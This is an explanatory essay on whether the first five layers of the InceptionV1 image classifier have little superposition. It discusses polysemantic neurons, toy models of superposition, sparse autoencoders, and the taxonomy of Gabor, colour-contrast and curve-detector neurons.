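# Early Layers of Vision Models as the Nearest Case of a Neural Network with Little Superposition

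## Features, superposition and the InceptionV1 network

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of trained neural networks do. Much of the field's early evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier that a team centred on Google published in 2014, and in particular from its first five layers, which researchers call early vision. Researchers can often tell what a single unit in those layers responds to, such as an edge at some angle, a patch where blue meets yellow, or a curve. Fewer units in the network's later layers can be interpreted this way, and such units are rare in large language models.

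The leading explanation for the difference is superposition, in which a layer represents more features of its input than it has units. Early vision seems to contain little superposition. If so, these five layers are the closest thing to a working network that people can read directly, and studying them may give clues about what superposition obscures in unreadable networks.

### Neurons and directions

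A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Each number in the new list is the activation of one neuron. The neuron multiplies the activations in the layer below by its weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. InceptionV1 uses the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights to make the network's answers match the labels on a large set of examples, in this case the photographs in ImageNet.

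Each neuron in a convolutional network applies the same small window of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. A curve detector therefore responds to curves anywhere in the image. Researchers count the resulting grid of activations, called a channel, as one neuron. At each position, a layer with 480 neurons produces 480 numbers, which form a vector in a 480-dimensional space.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, but it is hard to define more strictly. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which seems wrong because it makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes any that a protein-folding network has learned but chemists have no word for. The third,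 which they tentatively adopted, counts a property if a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to it. They admit that this definition is slightly circular. It is also hard to apply, because checking a doubtful case would mean training the larger network.

The usual working assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If two features are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, and their directions are W₁ and W₂, the layer's activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. Detecting a curve in a patch of pixels takes a nonlinear computation, but the layer represents the detected features together by adding their vectors. Elhage and colleagues give a practical reason to expect this. The next layer begins by taking weighted sums, so a neuron there can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction, but not otherwise.

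If a layer had no activation function, one could multiply its activations by any invertible matrix M, multiply the weights that follow by M⁻¹, and get a network with exactly the same outputs in which every axis represented something different. Nothing would single out the original axes as the directions for features. A ReLU removes this freedom because it acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the activations first would change which values it sets to zero. A layer of this kind has a privileged basis. Convolutional layers have a privileged basis, but word embeddings, the vectors language models use to represent words, do not. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it.

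### Three arrows in a plane

If a layer has only two dimensions but represents three features, the features' directions cannot all be perpendicular to one another. They can instead be spaced 120 degrees apart, like clock hands pointing at twelve, four and eight. A later neuron computes how strongly a feature is present by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction.

When only the twelve o'clock feature is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. The two spurious readings are interference, the false activation of one feature by another whose direction overlaps with it. Here they are negative, so a ReLU sets them to zero and the readings match the true strengths. If the four o'clock feature is also present at strength 1, the two arrows sum to an arrow of length 1 pointing at two o'clock, and the reading for each of these features is ½ instead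 of 1. If all three features are present at strength 1, the arrows cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were present.

So three features fit into two dimensions, with errors only when the features occur together. Sparse features, which are absent from most inputs, seldom do. Small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained on artificial data developed this same triangle, with two-thirds of a dimension for each feature.

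A plane has room for only a few nearly perpendicular directions. A space of n dimensions can hold at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones, within a fixed tolerance, grows exponentially with n. A layer of several hundred neurons can therefore represent far more features than it has neurons, as long as a little interference between features does no great harm.

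Elhage and colleagues also give a test for superposition. If the columns of a matrix W are the feature directions, then WᵀW contains the dot products between every pair of features, and the layer exhibits superposition if WᵀW is not invertible. With three directions in a plane, WᵀW is never invertible. Two directions at sixty degrees overlap, but WᵀW is invertible, and a suitable linear map separates them completely. So overlap is not enough for superposition, which requires more features than dimensions.

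A case in InceptionV1 made the idea concrete before the toy models existed. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the middle of the network that detects cars, with wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. The next layer has no such neuron and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that respond mainly to dogs. As long as cars and dogs do not appear in the same place, later layers can still distinguish them, and the network uses one fewer neuron. Because the network already had a clean car detector before this mixing, a failure to distinguish cars from dogs cannot explain it.

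### Polysemantic neurons

Those dog neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, while a monosemantic neuron responds to a single feature. Olah and colleagues describe another polysemantic neuron, in a later layer, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When researchers optimise an image to excite this neuron as much as possible, a technique called feature visualisation, they get whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork, each recognisable on its own. This suggests that the neuron isn't detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share. Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

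Polysemanticity is an observed property of a neuron, and superposition is a hypothesis about the layer that would explain it. People use the two words interchangeably, but polysemanticity can have other explanations. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, and the feature directions are perpendicular to each other but rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes. Both neurons respond to both features, even though there are no more features than dimensions. Rotating the axes back would separate the features without loss.

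*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives a less obvious case. It describes an imaginary network with a single neuron that either fires or doesn't. Each input contains exactly one of four equally likely features, A, B, C or D, and each feature calls for a different prediction. If the neuron fires only for A, the network can predict A with certainty but otherwise does best by splitting the probability equally among three options, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always splits the probability between two options, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training will therefore favour the polysemantic neuron, for reasons unrelated to superposition. The argument depends on cross-entropy loss, which is also standard for image classifiers. So a stray polysemantic neuron in early vision would not prove that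 the layer is in superposition.

A clean-looking neuron does not prove that superposition is absent, either. In one of the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, many neurons carried one primary feature with a large weight and one or more secondary features with small weights. Anyone who looked only at the inputs that most excited such a neuron would call it monosemantic. The legible neurons of early vision are good evidence that superposition there is low, but counting them does not measure how much there is.

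### The first five layers of InceptionV1

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1, a 22-layer network that set a new standard for classifying and locating objects in that year's ImageNet competition. The network's early layers are small compared with those of current models.

| Layer | Filters | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7, applied to the image itself | 64 |
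| conv2d1 | 1×1 | 64 |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 | 192 |
| mixed3a | 1×1 (64), 3×3 (128), 5×5 (32), pooling (32) | 256 |
| mixed3b | 1×1 (128), 3×3 (192), 5×5 (96), pooling (64) | 480 |

The early layers have 1,056 neurons in total, few enough for a person to look at every one. The first three layers are ordinary convolutions. A 1×1 filter, as in conv2d1, covers a single position, so it only recombines the channels there.

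Each of the two mixed layers has four parallel branches that receive the same input, and the network concatenates their outputs. Three branches use filters of different sizes, so one layer can respond to patterns at several scales. The fourth applies max pooling, which takes the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, and then a 1×1 convolution. The division matters for interpretability because a neuron's branch limits what it can compute. For example, a neuron in the 1×1 branch cannot combine neighbouring pieces from the layer below into a shape.

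Each 5×5 neuron in mixed3a would need 4,800 weights to cover all 192 channels of the layer below, and the branch's 32 neurons would need 153,600. To reduce this number, Szegedy's team placed a bottleneck in front, a 1×1 convolution that recombines the 192 channels into 16. The branch then needs 15,872 weights, about a tenth as many. The 3×3 branch has a milder bottleneck of 96 channels. In mixed3b, which receives 256 channels, the bottlenecks have 128 channels for the 3×3 branch and 32 for the 5×5.

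These bottlenecks contain 272 neurons that the total of 1,056 leaves out. Olah and colleagues multiply the weights on either side of a bottleneck together and treat the product as a single set of connections. This is convenient but ignores the ReLU in between, as they acknowledge. Claims that early vision has little superposition are usually about the 1,056 neurons. It would not be very surprising if features had to share directions in a bottleneck with 16 channels.

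### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer does hold more features than neurons, inspecting neurons one at a time will not find them all. The main tool for recovering them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites each activation vector x as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a direction from a learned dictionary, and fᵢ(x) is the strength with which feature i is present. The strengths come from a single layer with a ReLU, so none is negative and most can be exactly zero. Bricken and colleagues popularised the method on a small language model. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied the same equation to the five layers of early vision, taking the activation vector at one image position as x.

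The dictionary usually has more directions than the layer has neurons, which creates a problem because different descriptions can reconstruct the same activation perfectly. In the clock face example, the three arrows sum to zero, so adding the same amount of each to a description doesn't change the activation it describes. An activation that really consists of the twelve o'clock feature at strength 1 could also be described as 1 + c parts of twelve o'clock, c parts of four o'clock and c parts of eight o'clock, for any positive c.

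The sparsity penalty determines which of these descriptions the autoencoder learns. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a constant λ times the sum of the strengths. In the example that sum is 1 + 3c, which is smallest when c is zero, so training favours the description with a single active feature. The direction vectors must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the vectors to compensate. A larger λ gives shorter descriptions that fit less well. Using this penalty assumes that the true features are sparse, and if some are not, an SAE may well miss them or break them up.

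An SAE does not simply count the features in a layer, because the researcher chooses the size of its dictionary. For one layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions. Counting is also difficult when a quantity is continuous. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) examined InceptionV1's curve detectors, each of which responds to curves at a particular orientation, and found that both neurons and SAE features give a fractured view of one feature manifold, a continuous curve or surface in activation space where position represents the angle. An SAE uses a separate direction for each slice of the manifold, so the number of curve features depends on how finely it is sliced. This is awkward because superposition is by definition a claim about how many features there are.

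### Early vision as a proxy

The Circuits articles, a series on InceptionV1 that began in March 2020, started with early vision because it was easy to study. It is close to the input, only a few layers deep, and has a manageable number of neurons. The series is named after its unit of study, the circuit, which is a small set of features together with the weights that connect them. Olah and colleagues opened the series with three claims that they called speculative: features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits that people can understand, and analogous features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. They described their evidence for the third claim, universality, as anecdotal. It consisted only of a couple of low-level features that they had seen in several vision networks.

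In a 2022 paper, Elhage and colleagues gave the monosemantic neurons of early InceptionV1 as an example of what a network with a privileged basis and no superposition would be like. One could list the features of such a network by listing its neurons. They also argued that a model without superposition would be valuable even if it performed poorly, because it would provide a ground truth for studying superposition in other models. The InceptionV1 example is weaker evidence than later readers might suppose. It appears in a parenthesis with no measurement, and elsewhere in the paper they say only that "many" early neurons clearly correspond to features.

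*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) made the full argument for early vision as a proxy a year later. Its main concern was scale. A large language model may have millions of features or more, and listing them all would not amount to understanding the model. But the features of vision networks are organised. Many belong to families that detect the same pattern in different orientations or colours, and related families gather in the same branch. Olah expected much of this organisation to exist in language models too, but to be obscured by superposition. Features that share neurons interfere least when they are unrelated, he argued, so the most efficient packing puts unrelated features together and scatters related ones.

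Olah presents this as a conjecture and describes the essay's contents as extremely speculative. The direct evidence from language models was slight, consisting mainly of neurons that seemed to respond to a given word fragment in a given language, which could be seen as a simple family with two parameters. The conjecture also risks being unfalsifiable, because if researchers find no families in a language model, one can always say that superposition is hiding them. Testing it requires a method, such as the SAE, that can undo superposition well enough for a failure to find families to count as evidence against it.

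Researchers have also studied networks far smaller than InceptionV1, a 22-layer image classifier, but their simpler construction has not made them easy to interpret. A January 2024 post in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the online journal of Anthropic's interpretability team, reported a failed attempt to understand the hidden neurons in tiny networks that classify handwritten digits. It noted that the field had had little success with small but real networks in general, despite its successes with parts of InceptionV1. The post suggested superposition as one possible cause but did not rule out others, such as small models being peculiar.

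Superposition has since come to share attention with other problems. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah wrote that a year earlier he would have called it the field's most important open problem, and he went on to list the next hurdles. The aim that made early vision attractive is still current, however. Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) begins with the hope of reading a network's weights like a computer program, and gives superposition as the reason this can't be done.

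The case for early vision as a proxy rests on three claims: that these layers have little superposition, that people can read their structure for that reason and not merely because almost anything computed so close to the pixels would be simple, and that the same structure exists in other vision networks and in language models. Each claim could be false even if the others were true. Gorton's autoencoders found features in early vision that don't appear in any single neuron, which counts against the first claim, but the neurons people had already understood are still as legible as before. Similarly, the curve detectors of InceptionV1 could be clear even if language models were organized differently.

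## Why early layers should need little superposition

The expectation that early vision contains little superposition comes from toy models, in which researchers know the true features because they made the data. These models are usually taken to show that only rare features share dimensions. Early vision's patterns are common, so this seems to apply to them, but the numbers fit less well than one might expect.

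### Storing features in too few dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to squeeze a list x of n feature strengths into a vector h of only m numbers and then recover the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of one feature, and the transpose of W reads the features back. The bias b lets the network output a constant guess for a feature it doesn't store, or subtract a little interference. Each feature is active with probability p, in which case it takes a random value between 0 and 1, and is otherwise zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance Iᵢ and averaged over inputs:

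L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Importance stands for how much a real network would gain from representing the feature accurately.

Without the final ReLU, the loss behaves roughly like

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first sum falls as the network stores more features, and the second measures the error from interference. In this linear case, the network gains nothing by storing more features than dimensions, so it keeps the m most important and drops the others. With a ReLU, when feature i is active alone at strength 1, the error it causes in feature j becomes Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)². With no bias, this is zero whenever the two directions point away from each other, as in the three-arrow example.

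In a network with five features and two dimensions, when every feature was always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and did not store the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. In a larger model with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features began to share dimensions first, and the most important did so only when features were very sparse.

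Elhage and colleagues trained many models with two features and one dimension, varying how often the features were active and how important the second was. Each model either left out the second feature, stored it opposite the first, or used the dimension for it alone, with fairly sharp boundaries between the three outcomes. The researchers call this a phase change because the best arrangement switches suddenly where the losses of two arrangements cross.

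### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case can be solved by hand. Let A and B be the strengths of two independent features. Each feature is active with probability p, and when active, its strength is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance r.

Suppose they share the dimension, with W = [1, −1] and no bias. Then h = A − B, and the outputs are ReLU(A − B) and ReLU(B − A). If only one feature is active, both outputs are exact. If both are active, each output is too low by the smaller of the two strengths. The square of the smaller of two uniform values averages 1/6, and both features are active with probability p², so the loss is p²(1 + r)/6.

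The alternative is to store only A and always guess the average, p/2, for B. The loss is then r times the variance of B, or r(p/3 − p²/4). Comparing the two, sharing wins when

p < 4r / (2 + 5r)

This limit is 0.57 if the features are equally important and 0.16 if B is a tenth as important as A. For very rare features, sharing almost always gives a lower loss than dropping B, because the loss from sharing shrinks with p² while the loss from dropping B shrinks only with p.

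The limit also depends on what values an active feature takes. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) consider features that are either on or off, and find that sharing is better below p = 1/2 if the network outputs zero for the dropped feature. If it outputs p instead, which is a better estimate, the limit falls to 1/3. The same calculation for exponentially distributed values, where most activations are weak and a few are strong, gives a limit much more favourable to sharing.

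| Values when active | Sharing wins when | Limit on p for r = 1 | Smallest r for sharing at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | p < r/(1 + 2r) | 0.33 | 0.125 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | p < 4r/(2 + 5r) | 0.57 | 0.057 |
| Exponential | p < 4r/(1 + 3r) | 1 | 0.027 |

These limits compare only two arrangements. In a comment published with the work of Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the version without biases exactly and found a third. When both features are common and important, the best weights can be nearly equal and have the same sign, so the network stores something like the features' sum. Tuning the weights can only lower the loss of a shared dimension, so sharing beats dropping a feature at least as often as the table shows.

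### Why features line up with neurons

In the model so far, h has no privileged basis, so a network could give each feature its own dimension and still have no readable neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer, making it h = ReLU(Wx), and found that many neurons each represented a single feature.

A ReLU preserves a feature's direction only if that direction has no negative components. Two such directions can be perpendicular only if no neuron contributes to both. Fitting m perpendicular features into m neurons therefore requires a separate neuron for each feature.

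This model's weakness is that its hidden ReLU does nothing useful. If the hidden layer has a bias, training raises every neuron into the positive range, where the ReLU has no effect. Elhage and colleagues avoided this by training a network to compute the absolute value of each feature, which needs the ReLU and can be written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With 100 features, 40 neurons and dense features, each neuron served one feature. With sparser features, many neurons served several, though those for the most important features still tended to serve only one.

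### Applying the model to early vision

On this account, a layer will have readable neurons if its features are common, important and not too numerous. The early layers of vision models seem to meet all three conditions.

Edges and colour contrasts occur in almost every photograph, whereas a floppy ear occurs in few. Elhage and colleagues offer this difference in frequency as a natural explanation for why InceptionV1 has a larger share of polysemantic neurons in its later layers. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, similarly treats rare features as natural candidates for superposition and suggests that frequent ones may need cleaner directions.

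Early features are also widely useful. A network can use an edge detector to build detectors for curves, corners, fur and windows, so an error in it affects many later computations, while a detector for one dog breed's ears matters mainly for telling dogs apart.

Finally, there is only so much to detect in a small patch. A filter in conv2d0 covers 7×7 pixels in three colours, or 147 numbers, and the layer has 64 neurons to describe them. The patch is too small to contain a complex object such as a dog's head. This limit is looser than it sounds, because even a small patch allows a great many combinations of angle, width, position and colour. It is looser still by mixed3b, whose neurons cover much larger patches.

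All of this was proposed after people had noticed that early neurons were readable, so it shows that the toy model is consistent with InceptionV1, which is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

### Curve detectors are not common enough

We can use measured firing rates to test the first part of the argument, that features in early vision are too common to share neurons. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) reports that InceptionV1's curve detectors fire at only about 10% of image positions, and that 3b:379, the neuron studied most closely, fires at 11%. Curve detectors are a fair test because they are among the clearest neurons in early vision.

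At p = 0.1, the worked example favours sharing unless the second feature has less than about 6% of the first's importance. That threshold assumes uniform activations, which overstates the case for clean neurons. When 3b:379 fires, its activations follow an exponential distribution, for which the table gives a threshold under 3%. Most of this firing is weak, and clear curves appear much less often than the neuron fires. A lower p would favour sharing even more.

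Edges may well be common enough to need their own dimensions, but curves are not. If frequency alone determined which features get their own dimensions, curve detectors should share theirs with other features. They don't appear to, so something besides frequency must explain why.

### How many features compete for each dimension

The worked example assumes there is an extra feature worth storing. If a layer has fewer useful features than dimensions, its features don't need to share dimensions, however rare they are.

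Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, turn this into a problem of budgeting. They define the capacity of a feature as the fraction of a dimension it occupies:

Cᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

A feature perpendicular to all others has capacity 1, and two equally long, opposite features have capacity ½ each. Total capacity cannot exceed the number of dimensions. At the optimum, features that share dimensions must all benefit equally from a little more capacity, since otherwise moving capacity from one to another would reduce the loss. Features share dimensions when extra capacity brings diminishing returns, but when it brings increasing returns, each feature gets a whole dimension or nothing.

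Their toy network has to compute a weighted sum of squares, Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. Whether returns diminish depends on the features' kurtosis k, which is high when a variable is usually near zero but occasionally large. At k = 3 or below, sharing a dimension has no benefit. A feature that is active with probability p and then uniform around zero has k = 9/(5p), so sharing requires p below 0.6, close to the limit in the worked example. At p = 0.1, k is 18, and a feature shares a dimension if its importance is between about 12% (2/(k − 1)) and 100% of the level at which it would get a full dimension.

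That level depends on the number and importance of the other features, so the same sparsity can produce very different layers. In a layer with 480 dimensions and p = 0.1, more than 480 equally important features would all share dimensions. If instead each feature is 1% less important than the one before it, the formula predicts that about 410 features get a dimension each, about 210 share the remaining 70 dimensions, and the rest are not represented. Most of the layer would then be free of superposition, even though its features are no more common than in the first case.

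This is probably the best explanation for clean curve detectors, but it depends on how important features are, which is hard to observe. Elhage and colleagues listed estimating feature importance in real models as an open question. Without an estimate, saying that early vision has few useful features per neuron comes close to restating that it has little superposition. The model of Scherlis and colleagues also concerns dimensions, not neurons, so without the hidden ReLU it doesn't explain why the 410 features would be readable one neuron at a time.

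### Features that occur together

The worked example also assumed that the two features are independent, so both are active with probability p². If that probability is q instead, the loss from sharing becomes q(1 + r)/6. At p = 0.1 and r = 0.1, dropping B is better than sharing once B is active more than about 17% of the time that A is. For independent features, that overlap would be 10%, so a modest correlation is enough to keep a minor feature out of an important feature's dimension. If the two are equally important, B must be active about 92% of the time that A is before dropping it is better.

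Some early features occur together. Elhage and colleagues give the example of spatial frequencies, the fineness of the stripes in a pattern. White noise contains all frequencies at once, so neurons that represent it must handle all of them together. Other early features, such as left-facing and right-facing curves, seldom occupy the same position, which makes them good candidates for opposite directions in activation space. Correlation could therefore reduce superposition among some early features and increase it among others.

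A network can also merge features instead of dropping one or storing it opposite another. In the toy models, correlated features took perpendicular directions if there was room and nearby directions if there was not. When space was tighter still, the network stored only their sum. A neuron that represents the sum of two features that nearly always appear together would look clean to a person inspecting it, so some of the apparent cleanliness of early vision could come from merging.

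### Computing with features, not just storing them

The toy model recovers each feature through a separate ReLU, which removes the interference on that feature. InceptionV1 lacks this advantage because each neuron applies its ReLU only to a weighted sum of many features, and that sum includes the interference.

Shi and colleagues show that the best linear reading of two opposite features recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. In the worked example, sharing therefore gains nothing if A and B are equally important, because losing half of each is exactly as bad as losing all of one. If B is less important than A, sharing is worse than dropping B.

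A linear reading can work well in larger layers, where many features can overlap only slightly. But according to a theorem that Shi and colleagues review, the width needed to guarantee an accurate linear reading grows nearly with the square of the number of features active at once. If a tenth of 480 features were active at one position, that would be 48 features, and 48 squared is about 2,300. This is only a rough indication, because the guarantee covers the worst case and the theorem's lower bound applies when far fewer features are active. Still, it suggests that a firing rate of 10%, low enough to favor sharing in the worked example, is quite high for a layer whose features the next layer must combine.

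The hidden ReLU is another obstacle to superposition. A neuron's output cannot be negative, so it cannot store A as a positive number and B as a negative one. For example, Cammarata and colleagues found that curves facing the wrong way produce the most negative inputs to the curve detector 3b:379. The ReLU turns all of these into zero, so the network needs other neurons to detect those curves. A large positive bias would preserve both signs, as in the toy model that bypassed its ReLU this way, but the neuron would then be active almost everywhere, and 3b:379 is inactive 89% of the time. Features can still share neurons after a ReLU, but their directions must overlap positively, which causes the kind of interference that is harder to remove.

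Toy models of computation partly support the general point. The network of Scherlis and colleagues, which sums its neurons' outputs before the error is measured, allows sharing under a narrower range of conditions than the storage model does. For certain families of sparse logical tasks, Shi and colleagues report that m neurons can compute at most on the order of m²/log m outputs, whereas the number of dimensions needed to store those outputs grows only with the logarithm of their number. For 480 neurons, however, m²/log m is still in the tens of thousands. Having to compute makes superposition harder in early vision but does not rule it out.

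### Narrow layers inside early vision

The strongest reason to expect some superposition in these layers is their bottlenecks. The tightest, in mixed3a's 5×5 branch, reduces 192 channels to 16. If it gave each of 192 features a direction of equal length, some pair would overlap by at least 0.24, where 1 means identical, according to a standard bound that Shi and colleagues give.

Sparsity wouldn't help much here. If a tenth of the channels were active at a position, about 19 features would have to fit into 16 dimensions, and in general no decoder could recover all their values. The bottleneck therefore has to discard or merge information. That may do little harm, since the branch feeds only 32 neurons, which presumably don't use everything in the layer below.

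In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied how a network might merge features. They trained autoencoders on 12 artificial features arranged in a ring, so that each was most correlated with its neighbours. With fewer than six dimensions, the network also placed the features' directions in a ring. Neighbouring directions overlapped, which helped the network reconstruct the features because neighbours tended to be active together. With six to ten dimensions, the network used opposite pairs, and with 12 it gave each feature its own dimension. They also found that weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, encourages this kind of helpful overlap.

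Edge orientations form a ring too, so a bottleneck in early vision might combine neighbouring orientations instead of unrelated features. That would be compression, and by some definitions superposition, but it would be much easier to understand than a channel that mixes cars with cats. Even if the bottleneck did mix unrelated features, the neurons on either side of it could still each represent a single feature.

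### Clean neurons by luck

The reasoning above relies on training finding the best solution, but training may produce a worse one. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Random initial weights may tie two features to the same neuron, and training can then strengthen both ties, for example through a penalty that favours sparse activations.

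Such accidents can be common. With n features and m neurons, there are about n²/2 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in m chance of starting out most strongly tied to the same neuron. In a simple model, about half of these collisions are harmless, because the two features push the neuron in opposite directions and an output ReLU can separate them. That leaves about n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons, or 120 in a layer with 480 features and 480 neurons.

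Early vision layers can be expected to hold fewer features than the estimate, for two reasons. First, the estimate assumes that features never occur together, but two independent features that are each active at 10% of positions coincide at 1% of them. On Mixed3b's 28×28 grid, they would collide about eight times per image, giving training many chances to separate them. Second, the harmless collisions depend on negative activations, which a ReLU layer does not pass on.

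Chance can also make neurons cleaner. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) found that starting training with negative biases made neurons about as clean as the best penalty on activations did, with a lower loss. The starting point alone can therefore affect how readable a network becomes without hurting its performance. InceptionV1's clean neurons come from one training run, so we need to compare them with neurons in other networks to tell whether they result from luck or from little pressure for features to share neurons.

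## What neurons in the first five layers detect

The claim that early vision has clean neurons depends on knowing what those neurons respond to. In 2020 the Circuits researchers published a taxonomy that sorts the 1,056 neurons into families. They judged neurons by their feature visualisations, the photographs that excite them, and their connections to adjacent layers. They studied a few neurons for months and many others for only a few minutes.

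### From edges to fur

About 85% of the neurons in conv2d0, according to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a summary of the taxonomy, are either Gabor filters or colour-contrast detectors. A Gabor filter responds to a small patch of light and dark stripes that fades towards its edges, with a brightness pattern of roughly

cos(2πx/λ + φ) · exp(−(x² + y²)/2σ²)

Here λ is the width of one light-dark cycle, φ shifts the stripes sideways, and σ sets the size of the patch. If the patch fits only one or two stripes, the filter acts as an edge detector for one angle and one position. Colour-contrast detectors respond where a colour meets its near opposite, such as blue next to yellow.

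Both kinds dominate the first layer of every vision network the researchers examined, but InceptionV1's are unusually messy. The researchers guess that the training signal barely reached this layer, because the network predates batch normalisation and other techniques that make deep networks easier to train.

The most distinctive neurons in conv2d1 are complex Gabors, which respond to edges at one angle almost regardless of the edge's exact position or which side is dark. Some cells in the visual cortex of animals behave the same way. The network can build complex Gabors because Gabor filters usually come in pairs that are negatives of each other. If one filter's value before the ReLU is g, the other's is −g, and a neuron that adds their outputs gets ReLU(g) + ReLU(−g) = |g|, which stays the same when light and dark swap.

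Simple shapes appear in conv2d2, whose 3×3 filters can combine neighbouring positions. About a quarter of its 192 neurons are line detectors, which respond more to one long line than to a set of stripes. The layer also has detectors for tiny curves, corners and diverging lines, and one for a very small circle. Many other neurons respond to textures, or to a spot of one colour surrounded by another. The shape detectors fire moderately for incomplete versions of their patterns, so a straight edge that touches a curve detector's preferred arc excites it somewhat.

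Mixed3a is more varied. Fifteen of its 256 neurons are high-low frequency detectors, which respond where fine texture meets coarse or blurry texture. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) counts nine neurons in the layer that distinguish black and white from colour. Some of these nine fire when colour is absent, whereas detectors in earlier layers compare one colour with another. Mixed3a also has detectors for curves, small circles, eyes and triangles. "Triangle" may be a misleading name, because later layers seem to use those neurons mostly as detectors of several edges at once, or as part of the evidence for a convex outline.

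In mixed3b, some neurons still detect simple colour patterns, while others respond to crude head shapes. Thirty of the layer's 480 neurons relate to curves. Ten of these detect plain curves, and others detect circles, spirals and S-shapes. Boundary detectors respond where one object ends and another begins, whether the boundary is marked by an edge or by a change of colour or texture. Oriented fur detectors respond to fur that parts in a particular direction, like hair on a head, which is useful because the dataset contains many dogs.

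Some neurons didn't fit any family. Many in mixed3b can't be described by a simple pattern but aren't yet specific to an object. For example, some seem to be early steps toward detecting an animal's body part but still respond to many other things. Such neurons might be polysemantic, or each might compute one intermediate quantity that people have no word for. In conv2d1, the second layer, the researchers could not classify neuron 44. Gorton later found that it mixes brightness gradients, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns, so at least one failure to classify a neuron was due to real mixing.

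### Testing the curve detectors

Few researchers doubt that networks detect edges, but many have doubted that single neurons detect ears or cars. Olah and colleagues point out that curve detectors fall between the two, which made the ten in mixed3b a useful test case. Each responds to curves at its own orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels.

The Circuits researchers wanted to establish that curves cause these neurons to fire, that colour, brightness and texture have little effect, and that the ten neurons together cover all orientations. They also claimed that the neurons are pure, with no meaningful second function. Purity is the most important of these claims for superposition. It is also the hardest to establish, because it requires evidence about how the neurons respond to everything other than curves.

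Feature visualisation starts from random noise, so every pattern in the final image is there because it increased the neuron's activation. The method therefore shows what causes the neuron to activate, not just what correlates with its activation. To check whether a neuron also responded to something else, the researchers generated several images at once and added a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. For a neuron that responds equally to cats and cars, this should produce images of both, but for the curve detectors it produced only curves.

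The images also contained short lines at right angles to the curve, which the researchers call combing. They considered several explanations, including wheel spokes, clock-face marks and a side effect of how the network builds the detector, but did not settle on one. "Curve detector" is therefore a slight simplification even for the strongest responses. The method also reveals little about weak responses, which may have different causes.

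To study weaker responses, the researchers sampled ImageNet images from across the full activation range of one neuron, 3b:379. The strongest activations came from curves like those in the feature visualisation. Weaker ones came from curves that were too flat, slightly rotated or otherwise imperfect. Most images with activations near zero had straight lines or no arcs at all.

Many of the images that activated the neuron most strongly showed clocks, so the neuron might detect clocks. The researchers checked this by multiplying each activation in mixed3a by its weight, which gives its contribution to the neuron's value before the ReLU. When they turned the contributions back into pictures, they saw curves.

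One of them also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way, and images with no curve. The neuron's activation separated these categories well, and strong firing reliably meant a curve. But strong firing is rare, and many images that excited the neuron weakly had no curve the labeller could see. Extrapolating the labels to the whole dataset also implied that most curves made the neuron fire weakly or not at all.

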